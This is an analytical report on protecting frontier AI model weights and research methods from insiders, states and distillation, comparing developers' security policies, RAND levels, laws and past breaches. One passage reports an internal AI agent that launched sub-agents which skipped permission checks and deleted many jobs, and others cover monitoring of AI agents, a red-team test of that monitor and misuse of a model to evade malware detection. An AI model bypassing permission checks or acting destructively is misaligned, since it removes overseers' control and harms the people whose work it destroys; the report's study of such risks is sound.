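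AI developers would find it difficult to copy the security practices of intelligence agencies. Thiergart estimated that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and she considered government clearances too slow for the industry. She also thought that dividing information into sealed compartments, as secret programmes do, would slow research unacceptably. She was arguing for new methods designed for AI companies, so she had reason to emphasise the problems with the old ones. But the citizenship problem is hard to avoid, since a developer that employed only people eligible for clearance would lose much of its staff.

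AI developers probably attract stronger attackers too. The known thieves at vendors were an activist and two employees who wanted money. Foreign companies have already organised large campaigns to copy AI developers' models, and those companies' governments have an interest in the result.

State hackers also use the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation that used Claude to check whether security software had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29, the group that breached FireEye. The known targets were mainly Ukrainian and European organisations, not AI companies. But the operation suggests that AI developers now have to expect state attackers who can change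 their tools faster than the attackers who breached FireEye did.

The vendors' rate of publicly known thefts, about 1.1% a year, may therefore be too low an estimate for AI developers if the developers' defences are no better than the vendors' were. But developers can afford better defences, and the size of the weights gives them time to notice a theft, which a vendor would not have had.

### Ideas small enough to say aloud

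A rival can also catch up without any weights by stealing what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some concern training, such as a new way to arrange a network or select its data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run.

Insights are too small to be protected by their size. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Capping outgoing data at 10 GB a day, or even far less, would not prevent such a leak.

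Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights. Most come from RAND's earlier list of 38 for weights, and six are new:

- getting employees to reveal insights in conversation;
- learning them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the premises;
- watching or listening from inside;
- reading over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away.

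The experts judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and what former employees might reveal. These attacks succeed mainly because of staff mistakes or poor procedures, so they require little skill. The ratings are opinions from a panel of 20 people, not counts of actual thefts, but the known cases at AI developers are consistent with them. Linwei Ding took designs and software know-how from Google, and the recorder in OpenAI's conference room could have picked up ideas but not weights.

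An exploit is more like a research insight than like a set of weights, because both are small enough for one person to carry away and both can become worthless once someone else makes the same discovery. Thefts by vendors' staff are therefore better evidence about how developers will lose their methods than about how they will lose their models.

A large laboratory can gain more from stealing a training method than from stealing weights, because the method can improve every model it builds afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A competitor that stole this method before publication could have improved each new generation of its models.

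Protecting insights is also more disruptive, because people need them to work. RAND's main recommendation is to divide them up so that few employees know everything. At the highest level, this would mean no remote work on the most sensitive methods, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered strict physical security essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was necessary. A developer might reasonably protect its weights strongly and its methods much less, and RAND allows for that choice.

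### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation requires no break-in because anyone who can open an account can collect a model's answers. Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns in 2026 to several Chinese companies and counted the exchanges (each a request and its answer) it observed.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
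| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba prompted Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer and saved the results as training material for its own Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign drew nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Moonshot instead secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

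Anthropic is the only source for these counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. A joint warning by the NSA, CISA and the FBI describes the same practice and names some of the same companies, but does not confirm Anthropic's figures.

Egress limits offer little help here because the data leaves as ordinary answers. If the average answer that Anthropic's service delivered in Alibaba's campaign was 1,000 tokens long, or about 4 kilobytes, the total would be around 600 GB, which is smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

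A distilled model is only a partial copy of the original, and Brown and colleagues note that it usually performs much worse. It can still be dangerous, partly because the original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model acquire hazardous skills in biology or hacking even when the exchanges collected from the original contain little about either subject.

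Defending against distillation mostly means controlling who uses the model and what it reveals. Anthropic looks for accounts that act together, requires suspicious users to prove their identity, and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Stronger safeguards can also divert an attacker to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

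Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Restricting access makes distillation much harder, but it also gives a determined rival more reason to try to steal the weights.

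## The security levels AI developers claim, and what reviewers found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on protecting their model weights, and none of the companies promises to stop every attacker. Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers it excludes, and they include employees like the ones who stole from NSO and Trenchant. Reviewers have put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). Anthropic objects that the reviewers never saw its systems.

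### The insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. Both aim to stop criminal groups, but SL3 also covers insiders who act alone, while ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the best chance of stealing weights.

Anthropic widened that exclusion in the same month. Until then, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy page. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. In a footnote, Anthropic defined sophistication by access rather than skill, counting anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process weights or who could ask for temporary access.

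Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was mainly concerned that large numbers of people would get help with biological or chemical weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safeguards for anyone who uses it, than from theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to change the risk significantly. For models that speed up AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

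The number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the risk, because one thief can supply many users. Williams sold to a broker that resold his tools, and one employee of a Mistral customer made a model available to anyone. Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks is more persuasive, since a jailbreak is free to copy and running stolen weights requires a server. But a developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can block a jailbreak it knows about.

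Although Anthropic leaves these insiders out of scope, in 2024 it published plans for an insider threat programme, simulated attacks by insiders, and decoy weight files. The exclusion means only that Anthropic does not claim such measures would stop a determined person who has access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the same limits in an appendix on weight security, which a security blogger summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections cover cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. The admission is credible about Anthropic's own defences because it does not benefit the company, but it is an informed guess about its rivals, since Anthropic has presumably not inspected their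 systems.

Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. It also acknowledges that its measures against distillation and misuse make theft more attractive by comparison.

The appendix lists ten controls, including an egress limit and two-party approval. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redaction is defensible because publishing the weak points would help attackers. But anyone relying on a particular control has to assume it more likely than not has a limitation Anthropic has kept secret.

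### A plan for the company and a higher standard for the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

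The two standards differ considerably on the security of weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights |
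| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into stopping the best-resourced attackers; logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus protection against malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

The last row already applies to Anthropic, which said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic recommends that a developer in that position have defences that would hold off well-resourced attackers and stop its most privileged employees. Three months before the filing, it said that nobody had such defences.

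This doesn't break a promise, because Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry standard on its own. But if every rival with similarly capable models can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay its own development if necessary. Rivals are unlikely to meet that condition as long as no developer can stop a capable state.

In its outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI on balance prefers honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself what counts as one.

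The older policy gave less protection against this than its wording suggests. Anthropic wrote that policy too, and it narrowed ASL-3 the same month it began applying the standard. Nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic would have met the original, broader standard.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have security controls of a matching standard, such as layered defences, restricted access and checks on suppliers. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

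OpenAI does not tie its High standard to one of RAND's levels or list the attackers it should stop. It also names no attackers as out of scope, which sounds stronger than Anthropic's position but is harder to test. If an employee stole OpenAI's weights, an outsider could not tell from the framework whether the company had failed to meet its standard or had never meant it to cover theft by employees. An internal group reviews the safeguards, company leaders decide whether they are sufficient, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework also calls for regular third-party security audits.

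Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

DeepMind's security levels are targets that depend on what a model can do, and they do not show which level Google has reached. DeepMind adopts the principles behind RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists, so two assessors could disagree about whether a system qualifies. Internal councils at DeepMind and Google approve the response when a model nears a threshold.

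DeepMind recommends less security than Anthropic for models that could help with biological weapons, because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal syndicates and DeepMind's recommended level, SL2, does not. Both companies recommend roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but say that whether they adopt their recommendations depends partly on what other developers do.

### Whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders

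Anthropic has not made clear whether administrators at the cloud companies that host its models count as "sophisticated insiders", and critics have pressed it on this in an online debate.

One critic estimated that hundreds of people have both the opportunity and a motive to get at Anthropic's weights. Many work for other companies whose interests conflict with Anthropic's. If authorised access makes someone a sophisticated insider, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover theft by any of them, which few readers of the policy would guess. The critic's extreme case was the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind, who on this reading have authorised access simply because Anthropic uses their companies' computers. Either could then copy Claude's weights to study how a rival builds its models, and the standard would not cover the theft.

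The policy can also be read as treating a data centre's staff as suppliers, not insiders, because its security standards cover Anthropic's workforce, including the insider-risk programme, under one heading and suppliers under another. The exclusion would then not apply to those staff. But ASL-3 covers corporate espionage, so Anthropic would in effect be claiming that it can withstand a hostile company that owns the machines its weights run on, which is far more ambitious than claiming to stop a criminal gang.

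Anthropic's head of security replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in partners' clouds, and that it had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. His answer makes clear that Anthropic intends the same controls to operate in a partner's data centre, but not whether the standard covers an administrator there who gets past them.

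The debate produced a useful distinction between permission to move weights to new machines and permission to work on them unlogged. A developer can treat unlogged access as a breach, whoever is responsible. This defines a breach by what someone did with the weights rather than by whether they were allowed to access them. By the same standard, Isakov's copying at NSO would have been a breach even though his team had permission to open the files.

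### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the story.

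Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well both developers protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what a company needs against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the dangers the developers describe and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

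Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The assessments are not public, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

The objection is reasonable, because the weaknesses that mattered most in earlier breaches could not be seen from outside. A reviewer without access to Hacking Team's network could not have known about the bridge to its isolated source code. But if the reviewers missed some of Anthropic's strengths for lack of access, they probably missed some of its weaknesses too.

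Outsiders can also check part of the finding on Anthropic. ASL-3 excludes insiders whom SL3 covers, so a reader of the two documents could conclude that ASL-3 falls short of SL3. Anthropic's actual controls might still stop those insiders, but a reviewer would have to see the systems to know. OpenAI has published no comparable exclusion, so its rating depends on Rosen's judgement, the newspaper's two anonymous sources and reviews that outsiders cannot read.

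Whether a company is at or just below SL3 matters less than how far it is from SL4. Anthropic and its critics agree that neither company is ready to defend against a capable state.

They also broadly agree about why the gap persists. Rosen said closing it would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what staff can see, all of which could slow model development. She wants the American government to share classified threat assessments and its specialists' expertise. That would probably help, though the NSA and the CIA had both and still lost their hacking tools.

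### How much outsiders get to check

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have so far examined weight security only indirectly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even a complete review on these terms would test only what a company wrote about its security.

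Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, can demand an outside review of any risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report, and thought it should next time. Anthropic also commissions a third-party check roughly once a year that covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

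The rules are stricter for reports on models that cross the threshold for AI research. If Anthropic withholds information important for judging the risk from such a report, it must complete a full external review, in which at least one reviewer sees every section with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. After its November announcement, the company should find it hard to avoid a review of that report, and an outsider may finally read the six hidden caveats.

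The reviewers may lack the expertise to judge those caveats. Anthropic requires them to have experience evaluating models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not experience defending networks, though it may divide the sections among reviewers with different expertise. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

Reviewers tend to find more by testing a system than by reading about it. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models inside the company. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, according to the commentary on the August report, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

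That monitoring matters for weights because Anthropic treats its own AI agents, as well as its staff, as possible insider threats. It aims to log all critical development work centrally and have AI search the logs for threats, which it calls "eyes on everything". The August report shows that it had not yet achieved this. An employee whose AI use the company did not log set an agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

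An agent that copied files would not have drawn attention to itself in this way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the checks from being skipped, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

### What the law requires

So far, American state laws mainly require developers to describe their security rather than reach a particular level of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow it.

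This lets the public hold a company to its commitments, but it also rewards companies for promising less. A developer that promised to stop every insider and failed could face a penalty, while one whose promise excluded the most dangerous insiders would not have broken it if one of them succeeded. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also trivial for a company as rich as Anthropic.

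SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. None of the known thefts from surveillance vendors would clearly have met that test when the victim discovered it, so a developer might not have to report a comparable theft of weights under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act also requires a published safety framework, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

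The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors measure. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework could pass a developer whose framework excludes insiders and states from the threats it covers, without examining whether either could take the weights. The CIA's development network similarly passed its certification before Schulte's theft.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The duty is substantive, but "adequate" is vague. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

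A signatory to the code must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question an exclusion like Anthropic's. The office has not publicly ruled on whether a company can satisfy the code by covering some insiders but not those with access to weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy based mainly on the code might look like, but METR cautions that the example may not fully comply.

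The code is also much stricter than California about disclosure. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt. A theft the company never notices would still go unreported.

### Known thieves whom an accurate claim would exclude

The table shows which of the people and groups behind the earlier thefts would be covered by a developer's truthful claim to meet ASL-3 in full, if each had tried to steal model weights from a similar position.

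| Thief | Position | Covered by ASL-3? | Covered by SL3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phineas Fisher (Gamma and Hacking Team) | Outside activist | Yes | Yes |
| Yechiel Isakov (NSO) | Programmer with access to the product | No | Yes |
| Peter Williams (Trenchant) | Manager with access to the product | No | Yes |
| Joshua Schulte (CIA) | Developer with administrator's rights | No | Yes |
| APT29 (FireEye) | State espionage group | Probably not | No |

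APT29 is a borderline case for ASL-3. Anthropic excludes states with novel zero-day chains from ASL-3. The group got in through a corrupted software update, which is not strictly a zero-day, but this was still a novel attack by a well-resourced state, which the exclusion seems meant to cover.

Fisher committed two of the four known thefts of core product from vendors and their suppliers. A defence that stopped everyone ASL-3 covers, and nobody else, would have prevented only those two. SL3, if fully achieved, should have prevented all four.

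The insiders Anthropic excludes from its security claims include ordinary programmers such as Isakov, so a careful company should not dismiss the threat as remote. Four cases are too few to predict that insiders would commit half of all thefts of weights. An excluded insider could also still fail, because two-party approval, for example, could stop someone Anthropic does not claim to stop.

Excluding such people from ASL-3 also weakens its protection against the attackers it does cover. A criminal gang or rival company that cannot break in may be able to buy the weights from someone who works for the developer, as Operation Zero bought Trenchant's tools from Williams.

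## Which controls would have stopped each breach

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls around its weights, and the August report lists the same ten. The earlier thefts offer a way to test which of these matter most. RAND's experts disagreed more about which measures matter most than about which to include.

### How the controls work

Several of the ten controls make a stolen password less useful. A hardware security key is a small device that an employee taps to log in. It responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing an attacker can reuse. Device checks admit only approved machines that Anthropic manages. Another rule rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires.

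A list of permitted software lets employees' computers run only programs the company has approved. This blocks most malware, however it arrives, but some attackers use only programs already on the machine.

Network segmentation divides a company's systems into zones, so an intruder in a less sensitive zone cannot move straight to the weights. An egress limit slows copying out of the sensitive zones, and storage rules keep cloud accounts from saving weights outside the company's control.

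Two-party approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone gets access to the weights. Central monitoring collects logs from across the company, and software scans them for unusual behaviour. Developers also vet their staff and watch for signs that someone has become a risk.

### Six thefts against seven controls

The table covers the six best-documented thefts. Each entry assumes the victim had added only the control in question to its existing defences, the control covered the stolen material, and the thief kept to the same plan. "Stop" means the theft would probably have failed. "Reveal" means an attentive company would probably have noticed the theft while it was happening or soon after.

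| Control | Hacking Team | NSO | Trenchant | FireEye | CIA | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Reveal | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Two-party approval | No help | Stop | Reveal | Reveal | Stop | No help |
| Permitted software | Reveal | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Hardware keys, device checks, short sessions | Stop | No help | No help | Reveal | Stop | No help |
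| Segmentation | No help | No help | No help | Stop | No help | No help |
| Central monitoring | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal |
| Vetting and watching staff | No help | Stop | No help | No help | Reveal | Reveal |

These judgements are generous to the controls, since real ones have gaps and Anthropic keeps its caveats on six of the ten secret.

Egress limits would have done little to stop these breaches. The insiders at NSO, Trenchant and the CIA had physical access to the machines, and the material from FireEye and Google was probably small enough to fit under any practical cap. At Hacking Team, a cap of 10 GB a day would have interrupted the 290 GB copy on the first day and given the company a warning. But Fisher published the files 29 days after that copy, which was just long enough to take all 290 GB at 10 GB a day. Egress limits would protect model weights better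 because weights are far larger.

A list of permitted software might have blocked the program that recorded an administrator's keystrokes at Hacking Team. But by then the attacker, Phineas Fisher, controlled the main Windows network and could probably have changed the list, though the change would have been conspicuous. Such a list would probably not have stopped the FireEye breach, because the backdoor arrived inside a signed update to a program the company had approved.

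Hardware keys would have hindered Fisher more. Fisher moved through the network using passwords, the first of which came from a misplaced backup, and a physical key can't be copied from a backup. An intruder with access to the administrator's computer could still have waited for him to log in. RAND's SL2 makes this harder by requiring another tap of the key for any sensitive action more than about a minute after the last tap.

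The most useful control at the CIA would have been a basic one, requiring users to log in to the server again every hour. Schulte got his privileges back through an administrator session he had left open. With an hourly login, that session would have expired, and he could not have opened another after losing his privileges.

Suspending Isakov's access would have required even less of NSO. He began copying the source code less than two hours after his manager summoned him to the hearing. Requiring security staff to restrict an employee's access before such a summons would probably have prevented the theft.

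### Approval when the boss is asking

Two-party approval would have stopped Isakov only if it applied every time someone copied the code. Anthropic describes its version as approval of access requests. Isakov's whole team already had access, so a colleague's approval in his first week would not have stopped him in April.

The approver also has to be someone whose computer the thief can't control. Hacking Team's two system administrators would probably have approved each other's requests, and Fisher was inside both their computers. Hardware keys would have made the approvals harder to fake, so the two controls together are more effective than either looks in the table.

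At Trenchant, requiring an employee's approval to copy code would have been more likely to expose Peter Williams than to stop him. Employees would probably have approved his requests, because he was the general manager and managers often have legitimate reasons that they don't explain. But each approval would have left a witness and a dated record, which could have implicated him once the FBI reported that a foreign broker had the company's code.

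The standard for SL5 security by Thiergart and colleagues improves on this by requiring at least one of the two people to be a weight custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The company can also split a cryptographic key between the two, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone, whatever their rank. A manager then cannot override the system but could still pressure the custodian, so the custodian should report to someone the manager does not control. If the manager is the chief executive, that probably means the board.

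Even an independent approver can become careless. Anthropic's employees often have to approve commands before its coding agents can run them, and Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suspects that people stop paying attention because almost every command is harmless. Someone who approves hundreds of honest requests for weights may also stop paying attention, so keeping such requests rare helps.

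### Segmentation after an administrator's account falls

Hacking Team, Trenchant and the CIA all kept their code on a separate network and lost it anyway. Segmentation keeps out people who aren't authorized to use the inner network. It does little against administrators, who need that access to do their jobs, or against an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Restricting access by network location would not have helped at Hacking Team either, because Fisher could send requests from the administrator's own computer.

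Segmentation helps when attackers enter through a machine that doesn't need internet access. The table marks FireEye "stop" because its SolarWinds server was such a machine.

To protect the weights from a stolen administrator's account, a company has to limit what any account can do. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. A customer-facing service, for example, would accept text and return text. Researchers who adjust the model could send numbers through it and get results back, but could not open the weights file. The software needs careful design, because even a function that returns only one weight per call would let someone copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

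### Logs that the suspect can read

Central monitoring is the only control in the table that would probably have exposed all six thefts, but it would not have stopped any of them by itself. The case that it would have exposed the theft is weakest for Trenchant, because Williams could see the secure network's logs and supervised the inquiry into the leak. Monitoring would have exposed him only if someone he did not manage had also read the logs, for instance at the parent company, L3Harris.

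RAND recommends storing records of sensitive activity in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them, starting at SL2, and protecting the logs with hardware at SL4. Either measure would have made it harder for Schulte to delete hundreds of log files at the CIA. These measures don't determine who investigates a breach, but a developer can decide in advance that people outside the affected team will investigate any loss of weights and treat everyone with access as a possible suspect, including the team's head.

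Alerts also help only if staff have time to read them. In February 2026, an automated supervisor checking Anthropic's internal coding agents flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, staff were reviewing about 50 cases a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, but the company was sampling only 0.2% of some kinds of agent traffic. These figures cover AI agents, not access to weights, which Anthropic monitors separately. But FireEye found its intruders because someone followed up a routine alert about a second phone, and a team with thousands of alerts could easily miss one like it.

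### Vetting and watching staff

AI developers have started to hire from intelligence agencies and adopt their methods. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced models has a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

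These hires should help developers recognise how spies recruit people. Anthropic warns in its securities filing that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, which a check at hiring cannot detect. But there is no public evidence yet that the new staff have prevented a theft, and the agencies they came from did not stop Schulte or Harold Martin.

Thiergart and colleagues set out a more systematic scheme with five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. Employees at the middle level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

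Williams would have faced about three repeat checks while he was dealing with Operation Zero, but he would almost certainly not have declared the broker on a form. Linwei Ding of Google would have had to declare his Chinese company or lie about it. Investigators could have checked a false declaration, so the table marks his case "reveal".

The standard quotes official American guidance that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. That fits Isakov and Schulte, but there is no public sign of it in Ding's case, and Williams's colleagues seem to have trusted him. Watching for unhappy staff would therefore have pointed to two of the four insiders in the table. Such monitoring may also make things worse if employees hide their problems for fear of losing access.

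### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

Each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists some of what each level adds and compares it with the known thefts.

| Level | Some of what it adds | Failures it answers | Threats not seen in the known thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | No direct reading of weights; few central copies; decoys; attack tests that include insiders | Isakov, Schulte and Williams copying files; Hacking Team's stray backups | Intruders hiding in a data centre |
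| SL4 | Output limits and log protection in hardware; no personal devices near the weights; proof of how each program was built; vetting of investors | Schulte's deleted logs; drives at NSO and Trenchant; the altered update at FireEye | Reading a machine's stray signals; influence through investors |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; suppliers of extreme reliability | Williams working unobserved; FireEye's trust in a supplier | Tampering with chips; threats against executives |

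An attacker must also defeat two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Once Fisher was in the office network, essentially one layer protected Hacking Team's source code, and the administrators' bridge removed it.

The controls in SL3 would have stopped most of the insider thefts, and SL3 is also the cheapest of the three levels. The higher levels are mostly for attackers who can exploit unknown flaws and get at hardware. Thefts by states rarely become public, so it would be a mistake to drop those measures just because no vendor is known to have lost its tools that way.

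Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, had overwhelming support among RAND's experts. It keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, so a server administrator cannot read them. This would reduce the need to trust cloud companies' staff. The technology was not ready for everyday use when RAND wrote in 2024. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps: the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and chip makers do not promise that their protections will withstand physical attacks.

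### What the SL5 standard requires

The standard is a first draft, published in March 2026 and limited to measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to make developers ready, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though this does not commit either company to adopting it.

The developer would keep its most dangerous models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, it would store the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. An enclave would run only code that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody would be allowed to write and run code there interactively. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, so the limit would hold even if attackers controlled the software. The draft does not yet specify the cap.

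The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, no wireless devices, shielding to block stray signals, and double doors that admit one person at a time. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Williams could not easily have used a portable drive under those conditions.

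Other requirements address threats not seen in the known thefts. Accelerators, the chips that run the models, would need protection against tampering from the design stage onward. The company would also have to screen all incoming data for hidden content meant to corrupt its models, although, according to the draft, no known method does this reliably against a skilled attacker.

The earlier thefts give reason to doubt the draft's rule for moving weights between enclaves. The cap makes network transfers too slow, so staff would carry encrypted drives between buildings, which gives someone a legitimate reason to leave with a copy. The encryption and the two-person rule should make a drive useless to a lone thief, but Isakov and Williams both removed their employers' secrets on drives.

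The developer's own security chief would certify the building, though the draft lists this as an open question. The CIA's network was breached despite being certified, and a company's own officer would be under more pressure than a government inspector to approve a site that had cost billions.

The standard would also not cover any copy of a model that serves the public, since nothing on the isolated network can be publicly accessible. It is meant mainly for developers close to automating AI research, who would earn more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. A developer that also sells access to the model still has to protect the public copies some other way.

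### The price in speed and money

Much of the burden would fall on researchers. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others useless and harmful to legitimate work.

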